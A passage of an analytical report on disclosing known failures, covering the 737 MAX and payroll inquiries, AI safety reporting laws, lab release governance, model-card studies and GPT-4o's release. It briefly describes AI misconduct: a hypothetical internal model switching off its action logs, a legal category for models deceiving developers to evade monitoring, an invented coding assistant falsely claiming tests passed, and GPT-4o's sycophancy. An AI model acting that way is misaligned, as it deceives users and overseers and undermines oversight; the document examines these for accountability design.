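In October 2018 a 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the contributing factors. The same aircraft had behaved strangely on its previous flight, and an alert would have given that crew something specific to report and the mechanics a clue to the bad sensor.

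Boeing's engineers could argue for waiting because pilots had other signs of a faulty sensor, such as differing airspeed readings, and the alert did not call for any immediate action. The FAA later said that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that it had to work once it was part of the approved design. No one can say whether a working alert would have prevented the crash.

This argument supports delaying the software repair, but not the correction to the manuals, which was a separate and much smaller job. Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin stating that the alert was available only with the optional gauge. It could have told them this in 2017. A team that defers a repair to a later update can easily defer the warning to users as well, although the warning is most useful while the defect remains.

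### What investigators can and cannot learn

Inquiries obtain records that outsiders would otherwise never see. Chesterman's commission examined 60 witnesses over 36 days of hearings and issued 119 summonses or requests for information, according to Newman's *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry, Report* (2013). The Horizon inquiry has heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to a summary by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*.

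Even with these powers, inquiries can't always establish what happened. Chesterman wrote that it was impossible to know whether Reid had ever heard the details in the memorandum, because the two men who met remembered the conversation differently. Cipione had the incident papers but couldn't explain how number 376 came to be closed. Inquiries can also be political. The Queensland government that ordered Chesterman's inquiry had recently defeated the party that was in power when the system launched, so both parties had an interest in how the public read the findings. Miller (2013), a member of the defeated party, complained in *Queensland Health, Payroll System* that the state had spent A$5 million to learn nothing new.

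Hindsight affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Chesterman thought Cowan's report could not have been a clearer warning, but he read it knowing that the payroll had failed. A board member who had seen several alarming test reports before successful launches might have read it differently. Hindsight doesn't change the dates and wording of the documents. The parties rewrote the exit criteria in December 2009, regardless of what happened the following March, and Christle wrote down his billion-dollar estimate before the contractors confirmed it.

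The lack of a comparison group is harder to overcome. Suppose that 100 large projects face a strict final test and the managers of 60 loosen it. Ten projects fail badly, including eight with the looser test. Investigators who study only the ten failures will find loosened criteria in 80 percent of them and may conclude that loosening usually ends in disaster. In fact, 52 of the 60 projects turned out well. Loosening still matters, because 13 percent of the projects with a looser test failed badly, compared with 5 percent of the others, but nobody could calculate either rate from the failures alone.

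Chesterman describes a programme in Western Australia that was stopped after bad news. Like Queensland, the state had tried to centralise payroll and other office services for its departments. In June 2011 its Economic Regulation Authority reported that the scheme had cost A$401 million for minimal savings and recommended dismantling it, which the government decided to do the next month. The authority's task was to weigh the costs against the benefits. It was not building the system and had no launch date to protect, so it could recommend stopping without admitting a failure of its own. Queensland's board had no adviser in that position. Cowan was independent enough to give a clear warning, but his job was to test the software, and the people who weighed his findings had spent years trying to launch it.

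One case can't establish that this difference decided the outcome. Western Australia also stopped late, after most of the harm to its budget, and because it cancelled the scheme, nobody will learn whether the scheme would have recovered. The same is true of the A-12, which Cheney cancelled for default on 7 January 1991, before it had ever flown, according to the Department of Defense's inspector general. He was also responding to bad news, but Christle's warning alone had not been enough. Cheney acted only after the contractors had confirmed the overrun themselves.

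Delay is a less reliable sign that managers have listened. Queensland postponed its launch from November 2009 to March 2010, and the Post Office refused to accept Horizon in August 1999, yet both systems went live with serious faults. In both cases the parties used the delay to repair the system, but also to make the next test easier. A researcher comparing projects would need to record whether a system that failed a test later passed the same test or an easier one.

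## What AI developers must report, when, and who signs

In Queensland, the managers who had to pass the final test could also rewrite it. AI developers have a similar power, because under most rules for advanced models a company is expected to write its own safety plan, follow it and report on the results. As of December 2026, binding duties are in force in the European Union and California. Those in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

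| Instrument | What the developer reports | When | To whom | Who signs | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Model Report; serious incidents | At release, then usually every six months; incidents in 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office | The company | 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report; risks of internal use; critical incidents | At release; every three months or on the company's own schedule; 15 days or 24 hours | The public; the state emergency office | The company; no officer named | $1m per violation |
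| New York RAISE Act | Transparency report; critical incidents; disclosure statement | At release; 72 hours or 24 hours; every two years | The public; state authorities | The company | $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois SB 315 | Risks of internal use; critical incidents; audit from 2028 | Regularly; 72 hours or 24 hours; yearly | The state emergency agency and attorney general | The company; an outside auditor for the audit | $1m, then $3m (for violations generally) |
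| White House accord | Whether safety controls work | No interval set | A committee of the company's own board | No officer named | None |

The three states impose the fullest duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train "frontier" models, which California defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for general-purpose models, and companies can show that they meet them by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code's strictest chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under the code, the developer of such a model sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The report is due before the model goes on the market, according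 to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The developer has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to go ahead, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. Under this rule, a board rating the truck's brake would have had to record that its rating depended on wheel chocks.

Under the code, the developer updates the report when it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a change to the model. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update, require a full risk management process.

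Incidents have shorter deadlines. A developer has 2 days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends progress reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says companies must track relevant information throughout a model's life, including before any incident occurs. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting an incident unclear. A company could therefore decide that an incident doesn't meet them and that no deadline applies.

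Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement covers new models first and existing ones from 2027. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a Commission request, so a company can be fined for omissions as well as false statements. This helps only if the Commission knows what to ask for, although a badly deficient Model Report could also breach the company's other duties under the Act.

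### Three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this information is enough. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in one of a few ways the bill lists, such as a cyberattack. A developer can therefore comply without mentioning most ordinary failure modes.

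Release reports don't cover models that a company uses only internally. For these, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether they match what the company publishes.

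The law also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The ban does not apply if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception protects an honest error based on careful testing, but a sincere reassurance could still break the law if it reflected optimistic bias or ignored obvious warnings.

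But good faith depends on what somebody believed, and SB 53 doesn't require any particular officer to sign the report. If 30 people edited it, California's attorney general would first have to work out whose belief counts. A signed statement from one executive, listing the evidence the executive had read, would make this easier. It might also make the executive ask more questions before signing.

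The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, and it could be fined $1.5 billion under the EU's rule. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, dropped an audit requirement and added the good-faith exception. A small penalty may still deter a company if a court case would badly embarrass it, but the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to delay a launch.

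A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* worried that companies would now find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk. This seems plausible for interviews and blog posts, which no law requires. Silence is less of a problem in the reports, because leaving out a required assessment also breaks the law.

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All but one category of incident requires actual harm. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and nobody is hurt, California does not count the theft as a critical safety incident, but in Europe the developer would probably have to report it within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. The category that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its developer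 to get around monitoring. The behaviour must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a narrower version in March 2026. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Developers may know little after three days, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that they can amend their reports later. That should make it easier to report early without claiming certainty.

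In other respects New York moved closer to California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists false statements among the violations subject to these penalties. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York also dropped third-party audits, but it kept a disclosure statement that developers renew every two years, and it let a new state office add reporting duties.

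Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026 and requires an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this requirement as a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. The audits and the duty to have a safety framework both start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The deadlines for reporting incidents match New York's. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that developers must regularly send the state's emergency agency summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

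The Illinois audit checks compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Changes to a framework therefore matter. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could loosen a threshold, release a model that would have failed the old one, and explain the change up to a month later. The public would at least learn about the change, but requiring the explanation before the next release would be better.

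### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists who signed for each company, so every company has a named person who made the promise. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

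- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board.

The committee is to "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from both sets of auditors, in the wording reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A recurring problem in the official inquiries was that each layer of management summarised what the layer below reported. Direct reports could help, because directors can compare the teams' account with management's. They would need to read the reports separately, since a merged summary would remove the differences.

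The accord has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies also did not agree on what auditors must test. The accord requires no report to the government or the public, so companies can keep findings private. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts this with the president's June order for a voluntary scheme in which the government would examine frontier models before release.

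At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They "will aim to have" the board committee meet by the same January date. The auditors will start work up to a month before they have agreed standards to audit against. The auditors could use that time to help set strict standards, but a company that already knows which of its controls are weak could also argue for lenient standards.

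### Who decides inside the companies

These rules mostly leave companies to decide in their own policies who may declare a model safe enough to release. Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff compiled a report on what a new model could do, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to proceed. On high-stakes questions, they expected to first ask for comments from inside and outside the company. If they chose to proceed, they had to send the decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The policy did not require either body's consent.

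Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Every three to six months, the company now publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models and how well its safeguards address that risk. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also explain how the new model changes the analysis. The old policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

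Dropping the pledge weakened what a bad report could achieve, but it may make the reports franker. In Levitt and Snyder's model, the threat of cancellation makes honest warnings expensive. When a bad finding would automatically stop a launch, an Anthropic team had a reason to argue that the finding was less serious. Without the automatic pause, that incentive is weaker, but readers have more reason to ask what the company did about the risks. Comparing the Risk Reports with later incidents would show whether the reports are franker.

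The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decisions more clearly. Staff write one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, reviews both and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then accepts any remaining risk and decides whether to deploy. A board committee can examine decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

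At Google DeepMind, approval rests with committees. Under the February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff prepared a response plan when a model neared a dangerous level of capability, and committees such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed and approved it. Later that year the company said it would review safety cases before releasing models that had reached such a level, and in some cases before using them widely inside the company. Committee approval makes it harder for one executive to push a launch through, but it also makes it harder to tell afterwards who was responsible, unless the minutes record how each member voted and why.

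The US military refers grave risks to officials who don't run the project. OpenAI and Anthropic refer them to the chief executive, who also answers to investors for the launch date. Anthropic's second signer was only partly independent, because Jared Kaplan, the officer it appointed in 2024, was also a co-founder and its chief science officer. The chief executive can delay a launch and weigh all the downsides of doing so, while someone who wouldn't be hurt by a delay might refuse approval too readily. But the advisers are employees whose careers depend on the chief executive, so they have a reason to slant their advice.

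The European code addresses this conflict by dividing the work. A company meets the code's standard if executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing the risk and an executive who runs neither monitors it. A separate body oversees both. The monitoring executive is not responsible for launching products, but this helps only if that executive sees the test results directly and can take a disagreement to the board. Companies could also record the advisers' recommendation beside the final decision, so that directors can see every case in which the chief executive overruled the advisers.

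Other staff can object too. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about how the company applies it. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report violations anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, or to the board through a separate channel if the complaint was about that officer. SB 53 requires large developers in California to have an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the disclosures at least quarterly with directors and officers, except anyone accused in them. But its protections cover only employees whose job includes handling the risk of critical incidents. Other employees, such as a product engineer who finds a dangerous failure, have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

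### Calendars and events

Suppose a developer in California sends its quarterly summary on 1 April. The next day, its engineers find that a coding model used only inside the company sometimes switches off the logs that record its actions. The model isn't being released, so no transparency report is due. If the engineers conclude in good faith that the model wasn't deceiving anyone, or that the danger isn't catastrophic, there is no critical incident to report either. The state may not hear of the problem until the next summary on 1 July, 90 days after the engineers found it.

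Some failures may also never be reported. If a summary describes only problems that are open on the day the company writes it, a failure that takes 30 days to repair will appear only if somebody finds it in the last 30 days of the period. If discoveries are spread evenly over a 91-day period, the summaries would omit about 67 percent of such failures. With reports six months apart, the figure is 84 percent. Readers would therefore not learn how often the company's models fail or how long staff used a faulty one.

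Event reporting can close this gap only if somebody decides that an event has happened. In California, developers explain in their own frameworks how they determine whether a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new report. Several small updates could each fall below that threshold but together produce a very different model. A calendar report would capture the combined change because it is due even if nobody thinks a reportable event has happened.

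Another weakness of release reports is that staff write them when the pressure to launch is greatest. More frequent releases make this problem worse, as they did for the F-35's testers, because each one requires a report and leaves less time to prepare it. The quarterly summary usually falls at a quieter time, when a frank sentence is less likely to delay a product, but it may come too late to affect the decision to release.

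The European duty to update a report when its justification fails is the best answer to the gap, because it depends on what the developer has learned rather than on the date. It works only if the original report stated its assumptions precisely enough for an engineer to recognise when one has failed. An assumption such as "the model's logs are always on" is precise enough, unlike "monitoring is robust". Scheduled reports could be improved more simply, by requiring developers to list every serious failure found since the last report and when they found and fixed it.

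## Studies of what AI documentation says about open failures

Developers published documents about their models for years before any law required a safety report, and they mostly chose what to include. Several research teams have since read many of these documents to see how they deal with a model's weaknesses. The studies can measure only what developers wrote, so when a document omits a weakness, it is hard to tell whether the developer knew about it.

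### What the model card asked for

In a 2019 paper, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card to document a model's intended use, the data used to test it and any ethical considerations. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found that the proposal also covered unsuitable uses, factors that affect accuracy, ways to reduce risks, advice for users and the name of someone responsible, but not how developers would keep the model accurate after release. A developer could therefore follow the template by describing a weakness on release day and never report whether it had been fixed.

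Puhlfürß and colleagues drew up 43 requirements for a model's documentation, mainly from 26 AI ethics guidelines and three documentation frameworks. They then recorded which requirements they could find in ten model cards. They picked five at random from cards that earlier studies had praised, and five from the models trending in early 2025 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One author did most of the coding in each of three rounds, with a colleague's help.

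The ten cards together met only 15 of the 43 requirements. Four of the praised cards and two of the trending ones included some risk assessment. Four praised cards advised users how to reduce those risks, but no trending card did. Only one of the ten gave a contact for the people responsible, and none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate or report harm to the public.

Ten cards are too few for reliable percentages, and the coding was generous because a brief mention could count as much as a full account. Puhlfürß and colleagues counted four praised cards as having a risk assessment, even though they found that the cards mostly covered bias and performance limits. They suspect that some developers treat model cards as marketing.

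### Half a million cards

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) covered far more cards in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* by having software do most of the reading. They collected all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched for sections on risks, limitations, misuse and similar topics. Such sections appeared in 64,116 cards, or 14 percent. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the template's request for risk information unanswered, and others only pointed to another card. Only 9,668 cards, about 2 percent of the total, described an actual risk.

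The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract the risks and sort them into categories. Its results matched those of human readers on 90 percent of a 50-card sample for extraction and 84 percent of a 50-risk sample for sorting. Ninety-six percent of the risk sections exactly duplicated another one. After removing duplicates by software and by hand, the team had 2,863 distinct risks.

Many of these warnings were too vague to help anyone. A user can't act on a warning that a model "makes mistakes", but can respond to one about texts longer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words) by shortening the text or testing the model on longer ones.

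Risk documentation also became rarer. In a snapshot from October 2022, 17 percent of cards had a risk section, compared with 14 percent in 2024. The share of cards that named an actual risk in that section fell much further, from at least 13 percent to 2 percent, calculated from the study's counts. The number of cards grew fourteenfold in those two years, and many newcomers probably uploaded a variant of somebody else's model and left the template blank, so the decline doesn't show that the same developers became more secretive.

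Rao and colleagues compared the risks in the cards with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, where volunteers collect news reports of harm involving AI:

| Kind of risk | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Poor performance and other system failures | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
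| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 2% |

The largest gap is in malicious use, which consists mostly of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Developers seem to think much less about what criminals will do with a model than about its errors. But most of the incidents did not involve the models in the cards, and one concerned a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. The table therefore can't show that any developer left out a failure it knew about. It also compares shares, so if developers wrote more about bias and the same amount about malicious use, the share for malicious use would still fall.

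### Test results without the conditions

Developers of leading models publish many test results, but a failure rate is hard to interpret without the conditions of the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They checked whether each result came with the few settings another team would need to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary at random.

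At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had tested, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the settings and developers supplied none. For 98 percent of all pairs, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in about half of cases, though some of these differences may be due to chance.

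Reuel and colleagues also found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation they looked for, or about three of 28 fields. This figure probably understates how well the benchmarks are documented. The researchers had a detailed description on file for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and some fields for the rest may have been empty because nobody had yet collected the information. The missing test settings are a more serious finding because they concern each published result, although the researchers may have missed some of those settings too.

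Documentation is also sparse for AI agents, products that carry out tasks in several steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. Only four had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because an agent can take actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email, that tests of the model alone may not cover.

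AI companies may have become less transparent overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators and reported an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024. It found that companies usually disclosed tests of their models' risks but gave too little detail about the methods for others to reproduce the tests.

The drop in the average is hard to interpret. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* also notes, and made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored higher, so the score partly measures effort spent on the index. Still, Wan and colleagues found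 that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information, which a stricter standard can't explain. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Cards that stay up to date

A reader also needs to know what has happened to a failure since the developer published the card. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, developers update few system cards over time to log failures and repairs, and they do not list the safety incidents they have fixed in the current release. The researchers give no sample or coding method for these claims, which makes them informed opinion rather than a count.

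One paper proposes a card with a hazard log that gives each hazard an identifying number, an estimated probability and a description of the safeguards against it. In the paper's invented example, people get dangerous medical advice from a health chatbot by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer tightens a filter, changes the chatbot's instructions and publishes a new version of the card, with an entry that gives the date, the failure and both changes.

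The entry omits how often the trick worked before or after the repair. It links to an incident report, but the link is internal, so outsiders can't read it. Users also learn of the problem only after the developer has deployed the fix, although they needed the warning most while the chatbot was still giving dangerous advice. A living record should therefore include a failure as soon as the developer confirms it.

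### A full entry on an open failure

Eight items would tell a reader most of what they need to know about an open failure. The example below is an invented entry for a coding assistant:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | The assistant sometimes claims that a program passed its tests when it never ran them |
| Rate | 18 of 600 tasks (3%), including 15 of the 60 tasks with tests longer than ten minutes (25%) |
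| Test conditions | Version 4.2, default settings, ordinary requests; staff checked each claim against the computer's log |
| Severity | High, because a user could install faulty software that seems to have passed |
| Mitigation | Since 3 March, the assistant has to quote the log in its answer |
| What remains | In a retest after the change, the claim was still false in 6 of 60 long tasks (10%) |
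| Owner | The head of coding products |
| Next review | 1 June, or sooner if users report more cases |

The two rates matter for the same reason as the temperature in the truck's brake trial. A company whose tests take an hour would badly underestimate its risk if it saw only the 3 percent rate. Without the line on what remains, readers might assume the mitigation had solved the problem. The owner gives users somebody to ask, and the review date lets them notice if the developer has forgotten the failure.

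Few published passages have been analysed at this level of detail. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Two passages that Samadi discusses concern a model's potential to help someone make weapons. Anthropic's is from the Claude 4 system card and Meta's is from its safety report on Muse Spark. They describe dangerous capabilities rather than malfunctions, but the companies released the models with some of the risk still open, so most of the same items apply. Going by Samadi's account, the passages contain the following:

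| Item | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 | Meta on Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Present: possible help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Present: elevated risk in chemistry and biology |
| Rate | Not in Samadi's account | Not in Samadi's account |
| Test conditions | Partly: outside groups also assessed the model before release | Partly: Meta separated the risk before and after safeguards |
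| Severity | Present: Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed its stricter "ASL-3" protections | Present: probably "high" before safeguards |
| Mitigation | Present: the ASL-3 protections | Present: several layers of safeguards |
| What remains | Partly: doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold | Present: a remaining risk that Meta judged acceptable for its Meta AI product |
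| Owner | Not in Samadi's account | Not in Samadi's account |
| Next review | Partly: continued monitoring | Not in Samadi's account |

The table is better evidence of what the documents contain than of what they lack. Samadi was studying how companies build a safety claim and wasn't checking for the items in this list. The Claude 4 card is also 124 pages long, so a rate or an owner could appear elsewhere in it. Meta's report also includes scorecards and confidence intervals. But a reader told that the remaining risk is "acceptable" still needs to know how often the safeguards fail, because readers may disagree about what rate is acceptable.

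Samadi thinks the strongest documents let an outsider follow the reasoning from a test result to a threshold, a safeguard, the remaining risk and the decision to release. The assessment is one person's reading, without numerical scores, and a second reader might rank the documents differently.

### What silence can mean

In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) checked the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators for any tests related to child safety. They chose the models from popular leaderboards. Five, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no card. Of the other nine, three had cards with test results on explicit sexual content, and only OpenAI's two Sora models had results on child sexual abuse material.

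Kale and colleagues warn against concluding that the other 12 generators had no safeguards. Asking a model to produce such material is illegal in the United States, even for a test, so some developers test with harmless substitutes and others avoid the subject entirely. A developer might therefore have a good filter but no result it could publish.

A missing entry on a failure has at least four possible explanations:

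- The developer never found the failure. Some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
- The developer had fixed it before publishing the card.
- The developer knew of it but thought it too minor to include.
- The developer knew that users would want to hear of it and withheld it.

A model card that doesn't mention a failure is misreporting only if the developers knew about the failure, and readers can't tell from the card whether they did. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models have a certain failure, and that their developers find it in 150 models and disclose it for 90 of them. The other 910 cards don't mention it. Of these, 700 are for models without the failure, 150 are for models whose developers don't know about it, and 60 are for models whose developers know and have left it out. A researcher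 who counted all 910 as concealment would be wrong about more than nine in ten of them.

In this example, a card that doesn't mention the failure lowers a buyer's estimate of the chance that the model has it from 30 percent to 23 percent. If all the developers had looked for the failure with a test that detects it nine times out of ten, and had honestly published the result, a card with a clean result would lower that estimate to about 4 percent. Developers could therefore help their customers a great deal by listing the failures they looked for and didn't find.

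Outside testers can establish that a model has a failure, but they need internal records to find out whether the developer knew about it. An investigator could compare the discovery dates in the developer's bug tracker with the card's publication date, the same check a defect register would allow for a weapon. If the tracker shows that engineers had rated a failure as serious a month before the company published a card without it, ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation for the omission.

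### The case against fuller disclosure

The most serious objection to publishing more is that it can help criminals. Kale and colleagues point out that a card that shows which models have good safeguards also shows which don't. An entry with the exact wording that defeats a filter would be worse, since anyone could copy it.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues answer by citing the history of open-source software. Critics feared that public code would help attackers, but it also helped others find flaws and fix them faster. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest publishing a system's design, test methods and main hazards, while sharing the details of an attack only with trusted people.

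The comparison with software is imperfect because a software team can often hold back the details of a flaw until a repair is ready, whereas an AI developer may have no reliable repair for months. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download also can't withdraw the copies. These are good reasons to withhold attack methods, but much weaker reasons to withhold a failure's severity, its owner or the date of the next review. They hardly apply to the coding assistant, because nobody gains much from knowing that it makes false claims about slow tests.

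Developers also have a self-interested reason for caution. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that readers may treat a documented risk as proof of negligence, which could expose the company to lawsuits. A developer that publishes a frank list of risks may then look worse than a competitor that never tested its product. Buyers can reduce this disadvantage by asking every supplier for the same list.

Length is another problem. Few customers will read 124 pages, and Samadi observes that a comprehensive document can make readers confident before they understand its limits. Shorter summaries can also mislead. OpenAI's scorecard rated GPT-4o's overall risk as "medium", and readers may remember that word but forget which tests it was based on. A developer could list open failures first, in order of severity, and put the full results in an appendix.

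Numbers can also suggest false precision. The invented coding assistant failed in 6 of 60 long tasks after the repair, or 10 percent, but a sample this small is consistent with a true rate from about 5 to 20 percent. Laboratory tests may also understate the rate. OpenAI cautioned in its o1 system card that its tests gave only a lower bound on potential risk, and that the released model might differ from the near-final version it had tested. Developers can deal with this uncertainty by publishing the number of trials and a range, so it is a weak argument for publishing no rate.

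Keeping a card current takes work. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that software fill in much of it from test results and bug trackers, and that companies be able to block a release if any hazard has no mitigation status. Software can fill in version numbers and test scores, but someone still has to judge how serious a failure is. If a blank status blocks a release, a busy team also has a reason to write anything in the field. In Queensland, staff added payroll defects to a management plan before anyone had analysed them, because the launch criteria required only that a plan exist.

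A card can therefore have an answer in every field and still rest on poor tests. Reuel and colleagues describe their completeness score as a measure of "adequacy not rigor". Suppose the coding assistant's developer had tried it on 20 easy tasks and seen no false claims. The developer could have truthfully filled in the test conditions, named an owner and set a review date, and customers with slow tests would still have been badly misled. Before relying on a card, a customer should run a few dozen of its own tasks under its own conditions and compare the failure rate with the published one.

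## AI release decisions made with known failures

A published card gives a developer's conclusions about a model, but usually not how its managers used the evidence. For a few recent models, developers have described enough of the release decision for outsiders to compare what managers knew beforehand with what they told the public.

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published on 2 May, describes the evidence it had before the launch:

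| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the pre-launch checks did not cover it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Staff used other tests, such as those for deception, more to track progress than to block releases.

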